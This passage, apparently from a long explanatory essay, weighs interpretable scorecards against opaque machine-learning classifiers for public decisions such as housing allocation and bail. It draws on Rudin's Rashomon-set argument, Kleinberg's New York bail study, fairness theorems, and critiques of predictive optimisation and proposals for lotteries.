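An agency could instead keep an opaque classifier and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that the explanation is bound to be wrong for some people, because if it always matched the model, the agency could use it in the model's place. An explanation that matches 90% of the model's outputs is wrong for one person in ten, and those people have no way of knowing that theirs is wrong.

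An explanation can also predict the output correctly while giving the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, telling a defendant "the score is high because you are black" would misdescribe the calculation. COMPAS could still be unfair, because a tool can disadvantage a racial group without using race as an input.

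Other explanations are true but leave out too much. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, criticise statements such as "factors A and B are important in our decision". An applicant who receives one doesn't learn how the model used the two factors or whether others mattered. An agency might instead state the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt. This may help the applicant, but a caseworker who knows something missing from the database still can't tell how much to adjust the score. Rudin argues from examples like these and does not measure how often explanations mislead people in practice.

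Models with many inputs are also more exposed to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff get 1% of them wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a defendant's form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. For a five-line scorecard it is about 5%. This comparison somewhat overstates the scorecard's advantage, because one wrong answer out of five usually matters more than one out of 130, and an agency may be able to copy many inputs automatically from its records. But an applicant can check five answers in a minute and would struggle to check 130.

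Secrecy can keep people from challenging a score even when the formula is simple. Based on the documentation of COMPAS, Rudin thinks people could understand its formula if the company published it. Because the formula is secret, defendants can't recompute their scores, and some judges may not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is.

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers three published rules that were about as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Many people would object to using sex or age this way, but they could see it was happening because the rules are published.

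Rudin suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Rudin also proposes a weaker rule, which would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. Publishing models would remove much of the secrecy, but Rudin's proposals would also cover models that are public yet too complicated to understand.

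### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Such a ban would have little effect if accurate simple models were rare. Rudin and colleagues at Duke University argue that they are common. Their argument uses the Rashomon set, the group of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. The Portuguese dropout study tested its category rules against such a set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film Rashomon, in which four characters describe the same crime differently.

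Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as every model f in a given class for which

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the average error on the data and θ is the tolerance. If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%.

The argument assumes that the outcomes agencies care about are noisy. Two households may have identical records, but one loses its home because a relative falls ill, while the other keeps its home. No model can tell them apart using those records.

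The next premise is that noise makes good models harder to distinguish. Suppose a complex model misclassifies 5% of people and a simple one 10%. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the error rates become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. The error rates also become harder to measure. In a test on 1,000 people, the standard error of the complex model's error rate rises from about 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

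In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that analysts respond to noise by choosing simpler models. A complex model can fit chance patterns in the training data and then perform worse on new cases. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models. In experiments on 19 datasets, simpler classes had a larger share of models that performed nearly as well as the best in the class. When the researchers added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good decision trees increased on average.

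The last premise is that simple models can approximate complex ones. For instance, a shallow decision tree may make nearly the same predictions as a deep one. If most complex models have a simple model that closely approximates them, a large and varied set of good models probably contains some simple ones.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr illustrate this with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 has at least a 99% chance of including one of them. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 for the same chance. Real scorecards are not a random sample, so an agency cannot use these figures to estimate its own chances of finding a good simple model.

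Credit data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, fit the theory well. The company held a competition to explain opaque models, apparently assuming that entrants would need an opaque model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compared seven methods on the data and found AUCs from 0.757 for a random forest to 0.806 for an interpretable model that combined several small scores. An eight-layer neural network reached 0.792.

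The theory is less conclusive than the example. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that an analyst can't verify their main assumption, because it concerns how models would perform on the whole population. The 2023 paper states that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Noise also narrows the gap between models without closing it. The complex model in the example is still three points better, so whether the simple model belongs to the Rashomon set depends on how large a loss the agency will tolerate.

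Rudin (2025) restates the argument more carefully in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Breiman thought accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin argues that this trade-off disappears when outcomes are noisy enough and a simpler class of models can approximate the complex one well. The claim doesn't extend to tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the right answer is not random and neural networks do much better.

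Rudin also uses "simple" broadly, to include decision trees optimised by computer and additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. An additive model could show a risk that falls in early adulthood and then levels off, which a scorecard could not do if it added the same number of points for each year of age. Rudin thinks scorecards are accurate enough for many purposes but that other problems need slightly more complex models. The argument therefore gives an agency good reason to look for a model that fits on a sheet of paper, though a five-line model may not be enough.

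### Finding one, and choosing between several

Even if a good simple model exists, an agency may not find it. Many searches for such models are NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Building an interpretable model is also harder than training an opaque classifier on clean data. Rudin concedes that it can take a lot of computing and expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training.

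One reply is that an agency can estimate its chances of finding an accurate simple model before it starts the search. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard methods first. If they all perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. The results also give the agency a benchmark for judging the scorecard.

Rudin adds that the extra work can improve the predictions. On a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team used readable models, so power engineers could comment on them and point out problems in the data. Correcting those problems improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

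Equally accurate models can rank the same people differently, which is a harder problem. Liu and colleagues publish two five-line scorecards for estimating whether a breast lesion is malignant. Their AUCs on test data are almost the same, 0.853 and 0.859, and four of their lines are identical. The fifth line subtracts 2 points for an oval lesion on one scorecard and adds 1 point for being 45 or older on the other. The table applies both scorecards to two invented patients who get no points from the four shared lines.

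| Patient | Scorecard with the oval line | Scorecard with the age line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 50, oval lesion | −2 points, 22.8% risk | 1 point, 34.6% risk |
| Aged 40, round lesion | 0 points, 35.2% risk | 0 points, 27.8% risk |

If a clinic could see only one of these patients urgently, its choice of scorecard would decide which, and the accuracy figures would barely help it choose a scorecard. Semenova, Chen and colleagues found that adding noise to a dataset usually also increased the disagreement between its good models. This is a problem for the Rashomon argument, which relies on noise to make good simple models plentiful.

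Rudin, Zhong and colleagues see this variety mainly as an opportunity, because an agency can choose among equally accurate models the one that treats groups most equally or makes the most sense to its staff. For some datasets, software can now list every good decision tree of a limited size, and an analyst can use the list to see how much one person's prediction varies from tree to tree.

They also point out that opaque models have the same problem. Changing only the random numbers used in training can noticeably change how a complex model behaves. An agency that trains only one classifier has also picked one model out of many without seeing the others.

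This is a good reply to anyone who prefers opaque models, but it doesn't help an applicant who would have got a flat under another, equally accurate scorecard. It also gives officials a new kind of discretion. They could search the list for a scorecard that favours the applicants they prefer, and then truthfully say that no other model was more accurate. An auditor would therefore need to see the scorecards the agency rejected and its reasons for rejecting them, as well as the one it adopted.

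## The case for the most accurate model

In Jung and colleagues' tests, short rules that fit on a sheet of paper put about five more pairs of cases in every 100 in the wrong order than a random forest did. If the pairs were families applying for housing, then in each of those five the agency would rank a family that was going to keep its home above one that was going to lose it. People who want agencies to use the most accurate model available argue that every ranking error means passing over someone who needed help or detaining someone who could have gone home. On this view, throwing away useful information harms people, even if nobody can name them.

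In the invented housing office, Evans is one of these people, because the scorecard had no line for whatever the model found in the sixty fields. Anyone can see exactly why Evans lost, but that doesn't help Evans much. The model was wrong about Blum, so using more information doesn't prevent every error.

When a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, supporters of accuracy have no reason to prefer the opaque one. They disagree with Rudin about which to use when the readable model predicts somewhat worse, and about whether outsiders can hold a model to account without being able to read it.

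### Predicting who will miss court

The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared a predictive model with judges at bail hearings in New York City. The 2017 working paper describes records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the main results means a missed court date.

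The model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. It used defendants' age, current charge and criminal record, but not their race. Its AUC was 0.707, which is far from perfect, but its predictions still revealed some surprising decisions by the judges. They released 48.5% of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

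Comparing the model with the judges fairly was hard because, as in Jung and colleagues' bail study, nobody knew what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers began with a comparison that avoids this problem. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, since they knew what those people had done after release, and used the model to pick more of them to jail.

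The stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13 percentage points higher than the lenient ones did, and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Using the model to choose whom to jail could achieve the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. With an increase of 13 points, missed court dates would fall by 32.9%.

This comparison covers only jailing additional defendants. To simulate a policy that also releases people whom judges had jailed, the researchers assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. At the judges' release rate of 73.6%, using the model's ranking to decide whom to release would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have kept missed court dates at the same level and jailed 15.4% of defendants instead of 26.4%, a reduction of about 42%.

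Since judges may know things that aren't in the records, the researchers also tested a worst case, which assumed that every defendant whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court. The policy still achieved 58% of the original reduction in missed court dates or 44% of the original reduction in jailing, which means about 14% fewer missed dates or 19% fewer people in jail. A national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants also showed gains, though smaller than in New York.

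Most of the gain did not require a complex model. The full gain was 25% larger than the gain from a logistic regression, so the regression would have reduced missed court dates by roughly 20%. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what judges would usually do, and following its predictions produced about half the gain. This suggests that many of the judges' errors came from inconsistency, which a scorecard would also remove.

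The complex model had its clearest advantage among the riskiest defendants. The two methods agreed on only 30.6% of the people they placed in the riskiest 1%. Of the released defendants whom only the complex model flagged, 54.4% missed court, compared with 40% of those whom only the regression flagged. This matters to an agency that can act on only the top few names on its list.

The researchers also checked whether minority defendants were worse off under the model. Under the model, 90.1% of jailed defendants belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers capped the numbers of black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' levels, missed court dates fell by almost as much as they had without the caps. But the caps required ranking defendants separately by race, which a court might not be allowed to do.

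### What later studies of judges found

All these simulations assume that judges would always follow the model. Kleinberg and colleagues said that only experiments could show the real effects, and later studies of other tools have been less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool. The tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model of the time, made the decisions worse. *Man and Machine* (2026), a research review, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

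Judges' overrides may be part of the problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so a ban on overrides would also lose some good decisions.

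A recommendation can also affect judges in ways that have little to do with its accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges may worry less about making a mistake when they can point to a recommendation.

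The 24.7% figure in the New York study is therefore better evidence that judges ranked defendants badly than of what a court would gain by buying a model.

### How simplicity can be unfair

People often hope that a simple rule will be fairer even if it is slightly less accurate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some more complex rule is better on both counts. They consider an agency that ranks applicants from an advantaged group, A, and a disadvantaged group, D, and make four assumptions:

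- Each applicant has a true value, such as the probability of completing a course. It depends on the applicant's characteristics, x, and people with the same characteristics have the same value, f(x), whichever group they belong to.
- Group D has proportionally fewer people at each higher value. If f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x,A)/μ(x,D) > μ(x′,A)/μ(x′,D), where μ(x,A) is the share of all applicants who have characteristics x and belong to A.
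- A simple rule sorts people into cells by fixing some characteristics and ignoring the rest. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's true average value, and at least one cell mixes people with different values.
- Different sets of applicants don't have equal average values by coincidence.

They judge a rule by the average value of the people it admits, which they call efficiency, and by the share of them who come from group D, which they call equity. Their first result is that every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and better on both for some number. Their second result is that adding group membership to a simple rule that ignores it makes the rule more efficient but less equitable.

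Suppose a public training scheme has 200 applicants, 100 from a well-off district and 100 from a poor one. Applicants who passed an aptitude test have a 90% chance of completing the course, and those who failed have a 30% chance, wherever they live. In the well-off district 60 people passed, and in the poor one 20 did. To keep its rule simple, the scheme ignores the test. That puts all 200 people in one cell with an average chance of 54%, so the scheme has to draw lots. The table shows the average results for 20 places.

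| Rule | Places for well-off district | Places for poor district | Expected completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the test and draw lots | 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Ignore the test and put the well-off district first | 20 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Draw lots among everyone who passed | 15 | 5 | 18 |
| Admit people from the poor district who passed, then draw lots among everyone else | 0 | 20 | 18 |

Ignoring the test hurts the 20 people from the poor district who passed it. In the general lottery, each has a 10% chance of a place, compared with 25% in a lottery limited to those who passed.

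It also gives the scheme's manager a reason to discriminate. The average chance of completing the course is 66% in the well-off district and 42% in the poor one, so a manager who cares only about completions would put the well-off district first. Someone from the poor district who passed the test would then rank behind someone from the well-off district who failed it. If the manager knew the test results, the district would add no useful information.

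The last rule in the table illustrates the first result. It gives the poor district more places than the general lottery does and leads to more completions, and it never does worse than the lottery when the number of places changes. With 80 places, for example, it would admit about 47 people from the poor district instead of 40, and about 48 people would complete the course instead of 43.

But ranking by the test alone, the most accurate method that ignores districts, gives the poor district only 5 of the 20 places, while the general lottery gives it 10. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that this can happen. They prove that a better rule exists, but it may have to use group membership and need not be the ranking an accurate model would produce. Agencies can often take a poor district into account, but the law may stop them from using race in the same way.

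The theorem also fits some public services better than others. Its second assumption is plausible when an agency selects people who are likely to succeed, or releases defendants who are likely to return to court. But when a housing office ranks people by need, a poor group will usually have more people near the top. The second result then reverses, and an office with a crude rule could improve its predictions by favouring the poor group.

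A lower average in group D isn't enough for the theorem to hold. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which the averages are 0.1816 for A and 0.174 for D, but D has the higher average both among people with a certain characteristic and among those without it. In this example, a simple rule based on that characteristic and group membership cannot be improved on both measures.

The theorem's biggest gap for the debate about scorecards is that it covers only rules that sort people into cells, such as short decision trees. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether it extends to rules that add up weighted factors, as most scorecards do. They also compare the simple rule with the true values, which no agency knows. An opaque classifier just estimates those values, sometimes from records that are unfair to one group.

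### Ranking by need or by benefit

A model that accurately predicts who will do badly without help may be little use for identifying whom the help would benefit. In *Balancing Learning and Targeting in Predictive Allocation*, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder and Pim Welle, of the human services department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, write that most systems for allocating help rank people by their risk of a bad outcome. An agency can estimate that risk from old records, but to estimate the benefit of a service, it needs to know how similar people would fare with and without the service.

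Ranking households by risk can produce a very different order from ranking them by how much a service would help. Suppose a housing service reduces every household's log-odds of entering a shelter by 1. It would lower a 95% risk to about 87%, and a 50% risk to about 27%. The household at 50% would benefit about three times as much, but an agency that ranks by risk would put the household at 95% ahead of it.

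A scorecard could still rank households by benefit in this case, because the benefit depends only on a household's risk. Other benefits may depend on combinations of facts. A rent payment might help a family that has fallen behind after losing a job but do little for one fleeing violence. A scorecard that adds separate points for each fact can't capture this unless it also includes lines for the combinations, so ranking by benefit may require a more complex model than ranking by risk.

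Richer models also need more data, and data about benefits are scarce. The most reliable way to get them is to allocate places at random, but officials understandably dislike refusing help to the people who seem to need it most. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a compromise. Each person gets a probability of receiving the service, p(x), which is higher for people in greater need but never reaches 0 or 1. In its basic form, their method chooses these probabilities to minimise the average of

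1/p(x) + 1/(1 − p(x)),

while staying within the budget and keeping the average of p(x) × u(x) above a chosen level. Here u(x) is the person's need score. The sum is 4 for someone with a 50% chance of getting the service, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. It rises so steeply because an agency that serves almost everyone of a certain kind has hardly anyone left to compare them with.

Wilder and Welle tested the method on Allegheny County's records of 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. The method often achieved 90% of the best possible recall while needing less than twice as many people as an ordinary randomised trial to estimate the average benefit. For example, if a strict ranking reached 500 people who would otherwise have had the bad outcome, this rule would reach 450. The other 50 would go without the service so that the agency could find out whether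 it works. Because the researchers simulated the benefits, the study shows that the design is feasible but doesn't measure whether any county service works.

The results support an opaque classifier only indirectly. The need score can come from any source, including a hand-made scorecard, and the method does not determine whether need or benefit should come first. It is also designed mainly to estimate a service's average benefit. Wilder and Welle suggest that learning which programmes work may often matter more than choosing exactly the right person for each one.

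### Auditing a model by its results

Critics say opaque models can't be checked properly. One reply is that an auditor can check what a model does without understanding how it does it, much as regulators can approve a drug based on trials when nobody fully knows how it works. Such a check requires data on results, but so does testing a scorecard.

The simplest check is to run the model on cases that its developers have never used. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside 203,338 cases for this and planned to leave them untouched until the final version of their study. Independent tests can expose serious problems, as they did with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Comparing the system's alerts with patients' diagnoses was enough to show that it missed 67% of patients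 with sepsis, even though it issued alerts for 18% of all patients.

An auditor can also compare error rates between groups, although missing outcomes make this harder. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops a way to measure discrimination by a bail algorithm when courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release. Error rates are also harder to estimate precisely for small groups. If a model makes mistakes about 10 out of 50 people, its true error rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

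A randomised trial goes further, because it tests whether using the model improves the agency's work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where some analysts got their lists of cases from managers and others from an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, an effect that an auditor could have missed even after studying its code.

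These checks measure how a model performs on average, so they can't show Hong whether the score of 0.47 was a mistake. *Precision justice* points out that risk tools in criminal justice compare a person with the combined records of people "like" them. Even if the model is right about 95% of households, Hong could be in the other 5%, and the audit report would look the same. Staff also still can't tell how to adjust an opaque score for a fact missing from the database, which was Rudin's objection.

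Defenders of accuracy can reply that a scorecard's points also come from other people's records. Hong could add up the 4 points and see which lines produced them, but this wouldn't show that they were the right points for Hong. If the more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, some people who would have been refused a flat under the scorecard, with a clear explanation, will get one.

An agency could also show Hong all sixty inputs, let Hong correct any errors and rerun the model. Hong could then fix a wrongly recorded eviction notice, but would find it harder to argue that the model gives too much weight to hospital visits, because even the agency's staff may not know how much weight it gives them.

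## The case against ranking people by prediction

Rudin and Kleinberg would build different models, but both would use them to rank people by a predicted outcome. Some researchers think agencies should stop ranking people this way, however readable or accurate the model is. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that such systems rarely deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise, and that a simpler model would fix only some of the faults.

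"Against Predictive Optimization" defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and making decisions about them based on that prediction. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a set test score. The definition covers fitted scorecards but not hand-made ones, although the paper acknowledges that very simple models blur the boundary.

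They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight of the most consequential, from bail to life insurance. They looked for seven flaws and found evidence of all seven in every system. But they describe the evidence as partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, which they attribute to secretive developers and a lack of research.

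### Five flaws that a scorecard shares

Predicting who is most likely to have a bad outcome may not identify who would benefit most from help. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu and colleagues discuss an American programme that scored unemployment claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need benefits. Those with the highest scores had to attend job services. When an office had room for only some of the people with a given score, it chose among them at random, which allowed researchers to measure the effect of the services. People with moderate scores benefited most. A shorter formula for predicting long unemployment would still have put the claimants with the highest scores ahead of them.

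The recorded outcome may also be the wrong one to predict. Allegheny County uses its Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. No database records maltreatment itself, so the developers predicted whether a child would enter foster care or whether someone would report the family again within two years. People report black children more often than others, and parents who pay for private therapy appear less in the county's records than parents who use public services. A scorecard fitted to the same outcomes would have the same problem, though a reader might at least notice that using public services added points to a family's score.

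Third, a tool may not suit the place where officials use it, and nobody could discover this by reading its formula. The Public Safety Assessment, a short published scorecard for pretrial decisions, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A score that meant a 20% risk in the original data might mean 2% there, and a court using the standard threshold would jail people who pose little danger.

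Many social outcomes are also hard to predict with any model. In 2015, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed predicting which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, so that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, could offer the surgery to others instead. Giving the riskiest 10% of patients' operations to others would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues doubt that patients would accept a rule that is wrong about nearly four in five of the people it turns away. A defender can reply that the operations would go to lower-risk patients, so fewer would be futile overall.

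Finally, any predictive tool, including a simple scorecard, can be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly flag a larger share of one. Suppose police rearrest 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60% of those rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 50 defendants in the first group who are not rearrested, or 40%, but only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10%. COMPAS had a similar disparity, with a false positive rate nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones.

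### Appeals, gaming and the burden of proof

A scorecard helps most with the sixth flaw, that people struggle to contest decisions. A software fault in Allegheny County produced wrong risk scores for some families, who couldn't object because they didn't know about it. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, often using incorrect data, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest simple, interpretable models as a partial remedy. But appeals also need staff to explain decisions, check evidence and correct records, and their wages use up some of the savings that made automation attractive.

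Publishing a readable formula could worsen the seventh flaw, because people may change their behaviour to improve their scores. An American proposal would have allocated donated kidneys by how long patients were likely to live after a transplant. It failed partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have ranked higher, which would have given people with kidney disease less reason to protect their health.

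Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume a predictive system illegitimate until its developers show how it avoids these flaws. They set a higher bar for governments, severe consequences and burdens such as jail. They don't call for a ban, since they allow that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. That exception matters because several of the flaws also affect older methods such as category rules.

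### Managing scarcity

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objects that ranking tools help governments manage a shortage they ought to end. Her example is Los Angeles County's coordinated entry system, which she describes in *High-Tech Homelessness* (*American Scientist*, 2018), adapted from her book *Automating Inequality*. Staff and volunteers score homeless people with a questionnaire, and software matches those with high scores to vacant housing.

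In about three years they surveyed 31,124 people, of whom 9,627 got housing or related help, which could be a home or just a few hundred dollars towards a deposit. The other 21,500 or so had answered questions about sexual assault, mental health and drug use and got nothing. Police could obtain some of their personal details without a warrant. Chris Ko, who designed the system, calls it "necessary but not sufficient" and says the county needs permanent funding for housing. Gary Blasi, a lawyer for homeless people, calls homelessness "a carpentry problem" and says the system has drawn money and attention away from other parts of the problem.

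A more readable tool wouldn't answer this objection, since Los Angeles was already using a questionnaire that produced a simple score. But the system had cost a modest amount, about $11 million, not counting the housing itself. If a rent subsidy cost $15,000 a year, that sum would have housed about 730 people for one year.

Eubanks also fears that ranking leads the public to believe that the people who truly need help are getting it, which could weaken support for building homes. But Los Angeles voters approved higher taxes to house homeless people while the system was running. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, shares some of Eubanks's concern but concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent larger reforms.

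### Designing the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, calls work on algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage", because an agency uses a tool to cover up a failing institution and researchers then adjust the tool's error rates. Most of the debate about the dozens of formal definitions of fairness concerns a model's statistics. Narayanan thinks this is a category error, because fairness depends on the whole system of goals, rules, staff and appeals.

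When Kentucky introduced risk assessment before trial, for example, releases rose more for white defendants than for black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An auditor who compared only the model's error rates would have missed this.

Narayanan wants researchers to study how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", including questions that fairness definitions leave out, such as how dangerous a defendant must be to justify detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short jail stays do grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to detain.

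A developer needs to know a model's goal before building it, but the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials learn what they value by comparing actual policies. Narayanan therefore suggests that agencies may have to settle their goals while building and testing a system. He also suggests looking for ways to combine predictions with categories. These are proposals for research, and nobody has yet shown that a bureaucracy designed this way works better. Narayanan also grants that pressure over bias has sometimes worked. British police, for example, changed a risk tool after people complained that it flagged too many residents of poor neighbourhoods.

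### Testing a tool as a policy

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, by Liu and colleagues, proposes that agencies treat introducing a predictive tool as a change of policy and test whether it leaves people better off. Its 35 listed authors include all four who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, as well as Wilder and Ustun, who design methods for targeting and scoring.

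Critics of ranking people by prediction would start with the agency's goal and ask how a prediction would help achieve it. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to predict rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and works whenever it rains. Most public services help some people more than others, so predicting who is at risk isn't enough to decide whom to help. A large cash payment might be an exception, if it prevented homelessness almost every time.

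The agency would then test the tool, ideally in a randomised trial like the one at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Tests of such tools have had mixed results. At Georgia State University, a six-year trial found that data-assisted advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, although the trial tested the advice and the data together. In a trial with employment caseworkers, a tool suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. An observational study of Wisconsin's school dropout warnings suggested weak effects or none.

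Without a trial, it can be hard to tell what effect a tool has had. New Jersey's jail population fell after its courts adopted a risk assessment, but the state was also moving away from money bail. A trial in a small county may have too few cases to detect an effect, because the effects of social programmes are often small.

The proposal doesn't favour any method in advance, since an agency could test a scorecard or a lottery in the same way. Liu and colleagues also accept that an agency may have moral reasons to help the worst-off first, even if others would benefit more. They want the agency to state those reasons openly.

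### What critics would do instead

Sometimes an agency can help everyone. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances, and a court can send reminders to all defendants without predicting who will forget. Helping everyone is much harder in housing. The United States has one assisted household for every four very low-income renters, so it would need roughly four times as much housing aid to help them all. Wang and colleagues concede that changes on this scale take time and political will.

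An agency could also choose whole schools or neighbourhoods instead of ranking individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which ranking individuals does better only when inequality between the schools or neighbourhoods is low and the budget is high.

If places remain scarce, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, prefer a weighted lottery. In each draw, a person's chance is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of the claims of everyone still waiting. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that a person with a slightly weaker claim to something scarce should still have some chance of getting it.

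Suppose the invented housing office held a lottery that used scorecard points as the strength of each claim. There are 28 points in total, so Dahl, with 7, would have a one-in-four chance in the first draw. Over three draws, Dahl would have a 66% chance of a flat, Hong 45% and Gray 13%. On average, the lottery would house 1.9 of the four households that would otherwise enter a shelter, compared with two under the strict ranking. The loss is small partly because this scorecard ranks people imperfectly, and it would be larger with a better scorecard.

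Jain and colleagues also worry about agencies repeatedly rejecting the same people. If three programmes with the same applicants each had three places and used this scorecard, all three would refuse Hong. If they held independent lotteries instead, Hong would have about a 16% chance of being refused by all three. A weighted lottery makes the ranking less decisive, but it still relies on prediction because the odds depend on the scores.

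### When there are three flats to give out

Despite these objections, a housing officer with three flats to allocate on Monday still has to choose who gets them. Eubanks told NPR that she wouldn't want to be the caseworker with a handful of places for 50,000 people. Refusing to use a prediction doesn't increase the number of places, and if a queue or a lottery reaches fewer people in need, following the critics' principles harms people who are already badly off.

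One answer is that the number of places isn't fixed. Narayanan points out that an agency could spend the money for data and modelling on the service itself, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that expanding capacity can sometimes do more good than improving predictions. The Los Angeles figures suggest, though, that this money won't always pay for many more places.

The critics' better answer is that an agency can choose without predicting each person's future. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people. Wang and colleagues praise this order because it recognised the risks health workers had taken and because the public could debate it, and defenders of categories give the same reasons. Predictions still played a part, because officials knew that older people were more likely to die.

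The need to choose is also a much weaker defence of ranking when the outcome is a punishment. A housing office has to give its flats to someone, but a court doesn't have to jail a set number of defendants. If its predictions are too poor to justify detention, the court can release people and send them reminders of their court dates.

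## How much accuracy a simple model gives up

Supporters of scorecards and supporters of opaque classifiers disagree partly about how much accuracy a simple model gives up, which researchers can measure by fitting both kinds of model to the same records. Many of these comparisons use court records, and two American tools come up repeatedly: COMPAS, whose formula is secret, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published table of points.

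### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

COMPAS starts with 137 questions that defendants answer after an arrest. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, they include whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Equivant's software then produces one score from 1 to 10 for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. It labels scores of 8 or more "high".

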